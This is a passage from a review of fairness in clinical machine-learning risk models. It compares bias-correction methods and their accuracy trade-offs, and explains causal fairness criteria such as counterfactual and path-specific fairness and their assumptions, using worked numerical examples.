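Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published by November 2022. Researchers reported that their method had reduced bias in 30 studies, failed in three and had no effect in two. Two of the three failures involved recalibration.

This success rate is weak evidence. All 35 studies were retrospective, and none tested a corrected model in live care. Each team used its own definition of success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. The count itself is rough, since the review lists the study by Obermeyer and colleagues under "no effect" even though changing the label greatly reduced the bias there.

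The largest early experiment had much less encouraging results. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks on three databases: 199,000 inpatients at Stanford, 8.1 million people with US health insurance and 26,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission. The researchers tested six kinds of penalty at ten strengths across 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

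With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds made predictions worse within every group, and calibration generally worsened too. Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. One raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients at Stanford from 0.66 to 0.69. In another case, the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between the sexes left a larger gap than no penalty. Pfohl and colleagues caution that constrained training might have reduced performance less than the penalties they used.

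A follow-up study by Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), explains why such losses are to be expected. The best threshold depends on the harm and benefit of treatment. If these are the same in every group and the model is calibrated, the best threshold is also the same in every group. When prevalence differs between groups, a common threshold normally produces unequal error rates. To equalise them, a developer must move a group away from its best threshold, distort its predicted risks or make the model less informative.

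The researchers tested this on insurance data by predicting the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. They compared ordinary training on everyone against separate models for each group, several penalties, and training for the worst-off group, using the guideline risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. After they adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

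Strong equalised-odds penalties pushed predicted risks towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the error rates became unequal again. Ordinary training modestly overestimated risk in every group. A weak penalty and some of the other methods happened to reduce this error, so they sometimes looked better before the thresholds were adjusted.

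As Pfohl and colleagues state, the argument assumes that the labels are equally accurate in all groups, that the health service can treat everyone above the threshold, and that treatment is equally worthwhile for people at the same risk, whatever their group. Even when these assumptions hold, a calibrated model can serve a group badly if it cannot tell that group's high-risk and low-risk members apart.

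Later studies confirm that developers can close a chosen gap, though often with trade-offs. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the US to predict who would drop out early. Black patients dropped out in 60% of their episodes and White patients in 53%. The gap in false positive rates was much larger, at 25 to 30 percentage points depending on the type of model.

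Reweighing reduced the gap to between 1 and 5 points in all four types of model. Constrained training did about as well in the three types that could use it. Group thresholds reduced the gap to about 3 points or less in three types but left a gap of 20 points in the neural network, probably because most of its predictions were close to 0 or 1. However, Wang and colleagues found that these reductions often came with more errors in at least one group, and sometimes in both.

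Liu and colleagues compared methods for predicting which emergency patients would need admission, using one dataset from the US and one from Singapore. In the table below, "gap" is the largest difference, in percentage points, in true or false positive rates between any two groups defined by race and sex. "Accuracy" is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag).

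| Method | Gap, US | Accuracy, US | Gap, Singapore | Accuracy, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.6 | 72.0% | 29.9 | 73.3% |
| Reweighing | 20.6 | 72.0% | 24.4 | 73.1% |
| Constrained training | 3.7 | 70.6% | 3.6 | 66.4% |
| Adversarial training | 18.9 | 68.2% | 35.7 | 68.5% |
| Equalised-odds adjustment after training | 73.4 | 59.4% | 68.5 | 60.1% |
| FAIM | 14.7 | 71.8% | 23.4 | 73.3% |

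Constrained training nearly closed the gap, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in the US data and 7 points in Singapore. The much larger US drop that Liu and colleagues report, in AUROC from 0.790 to 0.706, is misleading because their constrained model gives only yes-or-no answers. The AUROC of such answers is the average shown in the table.

The adjustment after training more than doubled the gap it should have closed. Equalised odds does not inherently widen this gap, so a problem in applying the method to these combined groups more likely explains the result.

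Liu and colleagues' own method, FAIM, generates hundreds of models that are almost as accurate as the best one and lets clinicians choose among the fairest. It halved the US gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of the reduction came from leaving race and sex out of the inputs.

No correction method consistently performs best. *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models* (2025) tested several on models that predict underweight and obesity in India. Adjustments after training made performance more equal across castes and spending levels, partly by lowering it for the best-served groups. Constrained and adversarial training reduced overall performance more than these adjustments did. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical imaging benchmark in which the leading corrections did not consistently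 outperform ordinary training.

Combining methods does not solve the problem either. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) found in *FairSelect* that combinations reduced gaps more than single methods did in artificial data, but they had designed each dataset to contain the kind of bias that a particular method corrects. When they predicted strokes in real patients with an irregular heartbeat, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made matters worse.

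### Limits set by the data

Many databases lack the demographic records that these methods need. In their 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues could not test for racial gaps among the 8.1 million patients in an insurance database because it had no data on race. In the intensive-care data, they had to merge every group except White patients into "Other" because the smaller groups had too few outcomes. Wang and colleagues compared only Black and White patients for a similar reason, although their source recorded nine racial categories.

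Errors in recorded group membership can make a gap in true positive rates look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of cases, and the database assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. If the true positive rates are really 80% and 70%, the measured rates will be 78% and 72%, so a ten-point gap will look like six points. These errors matter even more when thresholds or recalibration differ by group, because staff would then apply the wrong group's rule to individual patients.

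Small groups make both the gap and its correction uncertain. A true positive rate of 80% measured in 50 cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 8 points, so a measured gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error for one group to 2 points requires 400 cases.

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (2026) shows how results from a small group can mislead. Adversarial training raised the true positive rate among people over 50 from 56% to 78%, but only nine people in that group had diabetes, so the model correctly identified just two more patients. The overall gap between age groups grew in the same test. When the researchers repeated the training from other random starting points, fairness improved modestly on average, but the results varied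 widely.

Checking attributes such as race and sex one at a time can hide a serious gap. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in Black men and White women but 70% in Black women and White men, with equal numbers of cases in all four groups. The rate is 80% for each race and each sex, so separate checks on race and sex would not show the gap.

Data quickly run short when a model is checked on combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. The Stanford database contained 7,813 Black patients, about 2% of whom died in hospital. Pfohl and colleagues set aside a tenth of the patients for testing, which would leave about 15 deaths among Black patients, an average of seven or eight for each sex.

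A correction can also preserve label bias. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with a disease, and doctors diagnose all of them in Group 1 but only 70 in Group 2. A developer adjusts the model until it flags 80% of the diagnosed cases in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity according to the records. If the model also flags 30% of the undiagnosed cases, it flags 80 of the 100 sick people in Group 1 but 56 + 9 = 65 in Group 2. Pfohl and colleagues (2022) recommend finding out how the error arises and looking for a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

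Finally, a correction may not last. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) uses the term "fairness drift" for changes in performance over time that differ between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* examined this drift in 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, using models trained on data from 2013 and tested every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps by race and sex changed over time even when the researchers updated the models to maintain overall performance. During periods of drift, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gap, so a hospital has to check each group again after every update.

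### Making a model worse to make it equal

Several of these methods can reach equality by harming the group that the model serves best. With the randomised adjustment described above, the model missed ten more cases per 100 in Group 2 and found no more in Group 1. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues oppose, and the hospital could have avoided it by not adjusting the model.

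The best defense of an equality requirement applies when one group gains. If a developer lowers the true positive rate from 90% to 85% in one group and raises it from 70% to 85% in another, and the groups have equal numbers of cases, the model finds more cases in total. Even a trade that reduces the total may be defensible if the group that gains has worse health to begin with or, as in the lung cancer screening example, if places are limited. An equality requirement also gives a developer a reason to collect better data on a neglected group, which a small loss of overall accuracy might not do. But this incentive works only if the developer cannot meet the requirement by degrading the model, which is usually cheaper than collecting data.

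Some people also value equality for its own sake, and may distrust a service whose providers know it works better for others. These concerns are a reason to repair the model or delay its use, but a much weaker reason to miss cancers that the model could have found.

The type of error also matters. In the opioid study, a false alarm might mean an unnecessary phone call or closer monitoring. The uncorrected models missed a larger share of the White patients who later dropped out, so a clinic could reasonably accept more false alarms among White patients if that helped it reach more of those at risk. That reason would not justify a correction that increased errors in both groups.

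Limiting the permitted loss of accuracy can rule out the worst cases. Alberola and colleagues reject any correction that lowers the average of the true positive and true negative rates by more than 5 points, but this still allows substantial harm. In their datasets, where 5% to 6% of patients had the outcome, a loss of 5 points could mean about one more missed case in every 200 patients, or nine to ten more false alarms in every 100. The limit applies to the average over all patients, so it could also allow a much larger loss in a small group. A hospital would need to see each group's error rates before and after the correction to know which groups lost accuracy when the gap narrowed.

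## Causal fairness criteria

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds and also described a limit shared by all statistical criteria. The paper calls these criteria "oblivious" because they use only predictions, labels and group membership, and ignore what a model's inputs mean. It proves that an oblivious test cannot distinguish between some pairs of models that many people would judge differently.

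### Two stories, one set of data

A version of their argument with round numbers uses a model that predicts a lung disease in two groups of 900 people.

| Predicted risk | Group 1: people | Group 1: ill | Group 2: people | Group 2: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 540 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 360 | 120 | 450 | 150 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 | 450 | 300 |

Suppose first that these numbers come from a breath test. The disease affects 20% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2, and nobody knows why. In both groups, the test is correct for two-thirds of people with the disease and two-thirds of people without it. The model combines the test result with group membership, so it predicts a risk of 11% in Group 1 and 33% in Group 2 after a negative test, and 33% and 67% after a positive test.

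Suppose instead that the disease comes from inhaling dust at work. In both groups the risk is 11% after light exposure, 33% after moderate exposure and 67% after heavy exposure. The model uses only exposure. People in Group 2 have dustier jobs.

Both stories produce exactly the table above, so every statistical criterion gives the same result for both models. At a 30% decision threshold, for example, each model flags two-thirds of the ill people in Group 1 and all of those in Group 2.

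The breath-test model would satisfy equalised odds if it dropped group membership and relied on the test. The dust model never used group membership. To satisfy equalised odds, it would have to flag people with moderate exposure in Group 1 but not people with the same exposure and risk in Group 2. One could reasonably object that the breath-test model rates people by their group, but that objection doesn't apply to the dust model, where any unfairness lies in who gets the dusty jobs.

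Hardt and colleagues show that both causal graphs can fit the same dataset, even one containing the inputs of both models, so an analyst has to know that dust causes the disease and that a breath test reacts to it. They therefore recommend using equalised odds to find problems that need investigation, not to prove that a model is fair.

### Structural causal models

A causal graph does not show how strongly one variable affects another. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a fuller description called a structural causal model. It has four parts:

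- the observed variables;
- background variables, which stand for everything outside the model that makes one patient differ from another;
- an equation for each observed variable, which computes it from its causes;
- a probability distribution for the background variables.

Take an invented model that predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission. X is the patient's group (the earlier formulas called it A), with 0 for Group 1 and 1 for Group 2. W is a score for the severity of existing illness, and Z is age in decades above 50. The equations for severity and predicted risk are

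W = 1.5X + U

Risk = 0.10 + 0.04X + 0.06W + 0.02Z

The background variable U covers every influence on severity other than group. Belonging to Group 2 raises severity by 1.5. People in Group 2 are five years older on average, so Z is 0.5 higher, but group does not cause age. To keep the example simple, age does not affect severity.

An analyst can use these equations to calculate what the model would have predicted for a person had they belonged to a different group. For example, a 60-year-old woman in Group 2 with a severity of 3 has a predicted risk of 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 34%. The analyst first infers her background from her data, U = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, then sets X to 0, for Group 1, and recomputes everything that depends on X. Her severity becomes 1.5, her age stays the same, and her predicted risk becomes 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 21%.

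### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a model counterfactually fair if this change of group would leave every person's prediction the same. Write S for the predicted risk and Sₓ for the risk the model would predict if the person's group were x. For a person whose actual group is x, the criterion requires

P(Sₓ = s | X = x, W = w, Z = z) = P(Sₓ′ = s | X = x, W = w, Z = z)

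for every possible risk s and every other group x′. Both sides describe the same person, with the same background. The formula uses probabilities because the data may not reveal that background exactly. The admission model fails the test, since the woman's prediction would fall by 13 percentage points.

A model meets this criterion if it uses only variables that group does not affect, directly or through other variables. In the example, these are Z and U. The model can therefore use U, the part of a patient's severity unrelated to group, but calculating it (U = W − 1.5X) requires the patient's group. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs, known as unawareness, can make the model less fair by this standard.

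Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show how a model that ignores race can still be unfair. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more likely than others to drive aggressively or crash. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. Similarly, suppose a pulse oximeter reads 2 points too high in Group 2. A model that uses only the reading will underestimate the danger to patients in that group. If the model also includes group membership, it can subtract the 2 points and recover the true oxygen level.

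The criterion works well here because the effect of group on the reading is an error, but it is much harder to defend in medicine when the effect is real. A counterfactually fair admission model must give the woman the same risk in both versions of her life, such as 27.5%, the average of 34% and 21%. If the original formula was accurate, her actual risk is 34%, and with a threshold of 30% she would miss out on treatment she needs. Similarly, a model of multiple sclerosis would have to give each woman the risk it would have given her as a man.

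Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence because they regard the outcome as tainted when a sensitive attribute causes it. They argue that their approach also avoids the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity. A developer would replace the label with the closest target that group membership does not affect. Under their assumptions, that target is equally common in every group, which removes the conflict. But a doctor can't ignore the part of an illness that comes from discrimination, as a bank might with default risk, because the patient is still ill.

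### Path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness applies the same test only to pathways judged unfair. The analyst changes the person's group along those pathways and leaves variables on the other pathways at their actual values. If only the direct path from group to prediction is unfair, the woman keeps her severity of 3, and her predicted risk falls from 34% to 30%. A fair model would have to remove that 4-point difference but could still take full account of her severity.

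The standard example of such a judgement comes from admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Plečko and Bareinboim show that a simple model with no direct discrimination reproduces this gap. In their model, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to apply to science departments, whose admission rate is 70 points higher than that of other departments, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A university that ignored department and favoured men by 14 points would produce the same gap. Unlike in the lung disease example, records of which departments people applied to would distinguish the two cases.

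Data cannot show whether the path through department choice is fair. Kusner and colleagues treat it as acceptable if applicants choose freely. In their version of the model, Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the difference in choices to societal pressures, and someone who gives those pressures more weight could call the same path unfair.

In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) prefer path-specific fairness to counterfactual fairness for health care because it lets them separate, for instance, discrimination by a clinician from unequal access to care. They also point out that most clinical variables could be effects of the sensitive attribute, so a model restricted to unaffected variables would have few inputs.

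### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

To apply path-specific fairness, an analyst needs to know how much of a gap between groups each causal pathway accounts for. Analysts can rarely draw every causal arrow among hundreds of clinical variables, so Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model sorts the variables into four sets instead: the sensitive attribute X, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome or prediction Y.

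```
X ----------------> Y      direct
X ------> W ------> Y      indirect
X . . . . Z ------> Y      spurious   (Z may also affect W)
```

The dotted line again marks an association. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes spurious effects as coming causally before the sensitive attribute, and direct and indirect effects as coming after it. The analyst does not need to know how the variables within Z or within W affect one another, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows between them do not change the size of the three effects. However, the model treats all mediators as one block, so someone who thinks that one mediator is fair and another is not has to draw the arrows between them.

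The effects have formal definitions. Let E[Sₓ] be the average predicted risk if everyone's group were set to x, and let E[S₁,w₀] be the average if the model saw everyone as Group 2 but their severity were what it would have been in Group 1. In the example,

Natural direct effect = E[S₁,w₀] − E[S₀] = 0.04

Natural indirect effect = E[S₁,w₀] − E[S₁] = −0.09

Spurious effect for group x = E[Sₓ] − E[S | X = x]

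The spurious effect compares setting everyone's group to x with observing the people who are actually in group x. In the example, the value for Group 1 minus the value for Group 2 is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The whole gap is then

Gap = direct − indirect + (spurious for Group 1 − spurious for Group 2) = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14

Plečko and Bareinboim measure the direct effect from Group 1 to Group 2 but the indirect effect from Group 2 to Group 1. An indirect effect of −0.09 therefore means that mediators add 9 percentage points to the predicted risk in Group 2.

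They reverse the direction so that the parts still add up when a mediator has a larger effect in one group than in the other. Suppose each unit of severity adds 8 points of risk in Group 2 and 6 in Group 1, and severity would average 1 if everyone were in Group 1. Suppose also that the total effect of group is 18 points and the direct effect is 6. The indirect effect measured in reverse is the other 12 points. Measured forwards, it would be 9, and the parts would fall 3 points short of the total. Conventions also differ between papers. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes an earlier formula by Zhang and Bareinboim that adds the spurious and indirect effects and subtracts the direct one.

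With each effect written as its contribution to the gap, the criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | Removes | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific, only the direct path unfair | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Path-specific, only the path through severity unfair | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Demographic parity, applied to average risk | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14 | 0 |

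Unawareness has no single gap to list in the table, because the gap depends on how the developer removes X. Deleting the term 0.04X from the formula would leave a gap of 0.10. If the developer instead retrained the model without X, and the direct effect were present in the outcomes, the model would give severity more weight because severity partly reveals the group, and some of the 4 points would return.

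Conditional statistical parity can match either kind of causal criterion, depending on what the auditor holds constant. Among patients of the same age, the groups differ by 0.13, which is the difference that counterfactual fairness removes. If severity is also held constant, they differ by 0.04, which is the direct effect. Both matches depend on the example having no unmeasured confounders.

How a variable is classified can therefore determine whether its contribution counts as unfair. Kashyap and colleagues classify diagnoses, medications and test results as mediators, and other demographic characteristics, earlier illnesses and the number of health care visits per year as confounders. They use the number of visits as a rough indicator of access to care and trust in it. If race affects access to care, as in the earlier graph of medical costs, visits are a mediator. Treating them as a confounder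 moves their contribution from the indirect to the spurious effect, so a model that removed only direct and indirect effects would leave it in place.

Averages can also hide unfair treatment. In an invented hiring example from Plečko and Bareinboim, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, while older men are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than older women. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average direct effect of sex on hiring is zero. Measuring the effect separately by age reveals the problem. Effects on individuals would reveal more, but Plečko and Bareinboim show that even a complete causal graph is generally not enough to calculate them from ordinary data.

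### Criteria that take the outcome into account

Counterfactual fairness ignores whether a patient would actually have become ill. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, proposed a criterion for medicine that does not. Individual equalised counterfactual odds requires equal predictions for a patient and their counterfactual version only when both have the same outcome:

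P(Sₓ | X = x, W = w, Z = z, Yₓ = y) = P(Sₓ′ | X = x, W = w, Z = z, Yₓ′ = y)

Here Yₓ is the outcome the person would have had as a member of group x. Suppose that among 1,000 patients in Group 2, 150 would have the disease in either group and 730 would be healthy in either group. Another 100 have the disease only because they belong to Group 2, and the remaining 20 are healthy but would have had it in Group 1. Counterfactual fairness constrains the predictions for all 1,000 patients, while the 2019 criterion constrains them only for the 880 whose outcome would be the same in either group. A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would satisfy the 2019 criterion but violate counterfactual fairness for the other 120.

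Pfohl and colleagues start from the idea that patients should not benefit less from a model because of their group. Counterfactual fairness ensures this only if a positive prediction is always beneficial and its value does not depend on the outcome. That may be true of loan approvals, but a healthy patient gains nothing from unnecessary treatment.

The criterion fits clinical care better, provided that the outcome Y is real illness. If Y is a recorded diagnosis, the exempt patients include those whom doctors would have diagnosed if they belonged to one group but not if they belonged to the other. The criterion would then not require equal treatment in exactly the cases that label bias affects. Analysts cannot observe which patients are exempt, so they have to infer this from an assumed causal model.

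Treatment creates a separate problem with outcomes. If doctors recognise that a patient is in danger and prevent the harm, the record shows a good outcome, and a model that warned of the danger appears to have been wrong. Amanda Coston and colleagues proposed in 2020 that developers use the outcome a patient would have had without treatment, written Y⁰. The counterfactual here changes the patient's treatment and leaves their group alone. Equal opportunity, for example, becomes

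P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, X = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, X = 1)

where D = 1 means that the model recommends action.

Suppose 100 people in each group would have a heart attack without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them in each group. Doctors had already treated 60 of the flagged people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2, and the treatment always worked. The records then show 40 heart attacks in Group 1, of which the model flagged 20, and 80 in Group 2, of which it flagged 60. The measured true positive rates are 50% and 75%, although the model identifies people at risk equally well in both groups. A developer who equalised the measured rates would introduce a bias. To avoid this, the developer needs to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment, which requires records of why doctors treated some people and not others.

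### When causal and statistical criteria agree

Under some conditions, a statistical criterion can be used to test for counterfactual fairness. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the right criterion depends on how group and outcome became associated in the data.

| Source of the link | What group affects | Matching criterion |
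|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Whether the record shows the disease, but not who has it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Who enters the data, together with the disease | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Who enters the data, together with the model's inputs | Calibration |

With measurement error, the inputs that group membership does not affect have the same distribution in both groups. A counterfactually fair model relies on those inputs, so it will flag patients in both groups at the same rate.

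Anthis and Veitch illustrate selection on the label with laboratory data, which cover only people who had a test. Both illness and social position affect who gets one. Suppose 10% of people are ill in each of two groups of 1,000. Everyone who is ill has a test, along with half of the healthy people in Group 1 and a quarter of those in Group 2. The data then contain 100 ill and 450 healthy people from Group 1, and 100 ill and 225 healthy people from Group 2. A model uses a symptom that depends on the disease and not on group, and it flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 31% of the tested people in Group 1 and 38% of those in Group 2. An auditor who required demographic parity would reject the model, even though changing a person's group would not change their prediction.

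For example, a clinic selects on the predictors if it sees people from Group 1 when their blood pressure is high but people from Group 2 only when it is very high. The Group 2 patients at the clinic have more strokes, but the risk at any given blood pressure is the same in both groups. A model based on blood pressure will be calibrated in both groups but will flag Group 2 patients more often. The match is with calibration of the predicted risks, and positive predictive values above a threshold could still differ, as Chouldechova's argument implies.

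Anthis and Veitch tested these results on income data to which they added an artificial group attribute and each kind of bias in turn. The counterfactually fair model's gap on the matching criterion was never more than 0.4 percentage points, while its gaps on the other two criteria ranged from 8 to 82 points. With measurement error, counterfactual fairness reduced accuracy against the biased labels from 83% to 77%, but raised accuracy on the original, unbiased data from 80% to 82%. A hospital that evaluated such a model on its own biased records would therefore measure a drop in accuracy even though the model's predictions had improved.

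The matches hold only if the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious". Group may distort the records or affect who appears in them, but it must have no effect on the outcome. This rules out sex differences in multiple sclerosis and the dust example, where group affects people's jobs and their jobs make them ill. Anthis and Veitch also assume that no effects cancel out exactly.

Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. They claimed that any counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, and that a developer can easily modify a model that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, replied in 2024 that the two are not equivalent.

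The original paper supports Silva's position. Kusner and colleagues proved that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity if the background variables it uses can be calculated exactly from the patient's data and nothing it uses is associated with group. This gives a useful check when both conditions should hold. In the admission example, if the calculated values of U differed on average between the groups, the assumed effect of 1.5 would probably be wrong.

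But a model that uses age does not meet the second condition. It can be counterfactually fair and still give Group 2 a higher average risk, because people in Group 2 are older. The selection examples above similarly show that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee equal average risk.

Demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. For example, an enzyme might be active in half of men and half of women, but each person's enzyme would be in the opposite state if their sex were different. A model that recommends treatment when the enzyme is active would select 50% of each sex, yet its decision for every patient would depend on their sex. The example is artificial, but patient records could not rule it out, because they show each person's enzyme state only for their actual sex.

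## What causal criteria assume, and whether the assumptions hold

Causal fairness criteria refer to things nobody observed, such as the illness a patient would have had as a member of another group. A causal quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. To divide a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects, an analyst generally has to assume that:

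- the causal graph is correct, including the arrows it leaves out;
- the records include every confounder of the effects being studied;
- each group contains patients comparable to those in the other;
- the way people enter the records does not itself create associations.

### A missing mediator

Leaving a mediator out of the graph can make an indirect effect look direct. Suppose the risk of an emergency admission is 10% for people with a regular doctor and 30% for people without one, whatever their group. If 20% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 have no regular doctor, the average risks are 14% and 22%, and the whole gap of 8 percentage points is indirect.

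If the records do not show who has a regular doctor, the analyst will attribute all 8 points to a direct effect. The hospital might then look for discrimination on its wards when the cause lies outside them. A developer who removed this "direct effect" from a model would make it underestimate risk in Group 2.

A substitute variable only partly solves the problem. Suppose the records show whether each person saw any doctor last year, and that 90% of people with a regular doctor did, compared with 30% of people without one. The risks in Groups 1 and 2 are 11.5% and 16.7% among those who saw a doctor, and 22.7% and 28.3% among those who did not. The analyst would still report a direct effect of 5.2 points, although the true value is zero. The visit counts that Kashyap and colleagues use are a similar substitute, so some of the effect of access could appear as a direct effect in their results.

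### Confounders that nobody measured

*Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality* examined whether air pollution explained differences in outcomes between Black and White patients in Louisiana's industrial corridor. It lists the usual requirements for such an analysis. There must be no unmeasured confounding between race and the outcome, race and the mediator (here, air pollution), or the mediator and the outcome. Race must also not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

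The researchers considered the first three requirements met because they had checked for significant associations among race, the possible mediators and the outcomes. This is weak support, since associations among measured variables cannot reveal an unmeasured confounder. The researchers concede that the last requirement is hard to meet, given the long history of racial inequality, and that they may have omitted mediators.

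*The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity*, a study of how much of the racial gap in dementia is mediated by inflammation, gives an example of how the last requirement can fail. A gene variant, APOE-ε4, is associated with both inflammation and dementia, and Black participants were more likely to carry it. Ignoring the variant leaves the effect of inflammation confounded, but holding it constant removes part of the difference between the groups from the analysis. Treating the variant and inflammation as a single block of mediators, as the standard fairness model does, avoids the problem but cannot show how much of the gap is mediated by inflammation alone.

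The same variable can also be a confounder at one age and a mediator at another. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because it reflects earlier history. Socioeconomic position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator, since race may have affected a person's schooling and work by then. Health records rarely contain either measure, and a current address or type of insurance reflects only a person's position as an adult.

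### No comparable patients

To estimate what would happen to Group 1 patients if they belonged to Group 2, an analyst needs Group 2 patients who are otherwise similar. Sometimes there are none. For example, pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, is associated with later heart disease, but there are no men with a history of it whose risk could be measured.

When the groups do not overlap in severity, the estimated direct effect of group depends on the formula the analyst chooses. Suppose Group 1 patients have severity scores of 0, 1 and 2 and risks of 10%, 15% and 20%, while Group 2 patients have scores of 3, 4 and 5 and risks of 25%, 30% and 35%. One straight line fits all six points, which suggests that group has no direct effect. But the data are equally consistent with Group 1's risk staying at 20% for scores above 2. Group 2 patients would then have risks 5, 10 and 15 percentage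 points higher than Group 1 patients with the same severity.

This problem grows with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations, so most patients in a detailed database have no exact counterpart in the other group. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual calculations with many variables can be unstable.

### Who enters the records

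People appear in a hospital's records only if they reach care. If group membership and another trait both affect who reaches care, they can be associated among recorded patients even when they are unrelated in the population.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a relative who can drive them to a clinic. Everyone in Group 1 lives close enough to get there alone, but people in Group 2 get there only if a relative drives them. Complications affect 10% of people with such a relative and 20% of people without one, so the true risk is 15% in both groups. But in the clinic's records the risk is 15% in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2, because every recorded Group 2 patient has a relative who can drive. An analyst who doesn't know about the relatives would conclude that belonging to Group 2 lowers the risk. A model trained on these records would underestimate risk for the half of Group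 2 who cannot reach the clinic.

If the records showed who has help, the analyst would correctly find that Groups 1 and 2 have equal risks among patients with help. The analyst still couldn't compare the groups among patients without help, because the records contain no such patients from Group 2.

Selection of this kind undermines many published causal methods, as Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. Almost all the causal fairness models they found imply ignorability, the assumption that if the members of one group had belonged to the other, they would on average have looked just like its actual members. Random assignment guarantees this in a drug trial. Birth sex is also close to random in a whole population, but not among people who have passed through some filter. In the paper's example, some of the men who applied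 to law school might not have applied if they had been born female.

They also derive a test that can show ignorability fails. In the clinic example, Group 2 members are half as likely as Group 1 members to enter the records. If ignorability held among recorded patients, belonging to Group 2 would halve the chance of entry for every type of person, so nobody in Group 2 could have a chance above 50%. But Group 2 members with a relative's help always enter, so ignorability must be false.

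Fawkes and colleagues applied the test to Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to evaluate fairness methods. Women were about 48% as likely as men to be in the data, even though the dataset included every woman in the census who met its entry rules, such as working a positive number of hours. Ignorability therefore fails, so path-specific effects are no longer guaranteed to be identifiable in these data. Researchers had estimated such effects from Adult in at least two well-known experiments. A dataset that passes the test may still violate ignorability.

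A developer who wrongly assumes ignorability may believe a model is counterfactually fair when it only satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data. Fawkes and colleagues say developers can avoid this problem by using a dataset that covers the whole population or is a random sample of it. National registers come closer to this than the records of a single hospital.

They do not extend the argument to race, because they think ignorability is implausible for race even in a whole population. In the US, a child's race is associated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. The standard fairness model partly allows for this, since it requires ignorability only among people with the same recorded confounders. Accounting for recorded confounders does not help when selection depends on something unrecorded, such as whether someone has a relative with a car.

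### What it means to change a person's race or sex

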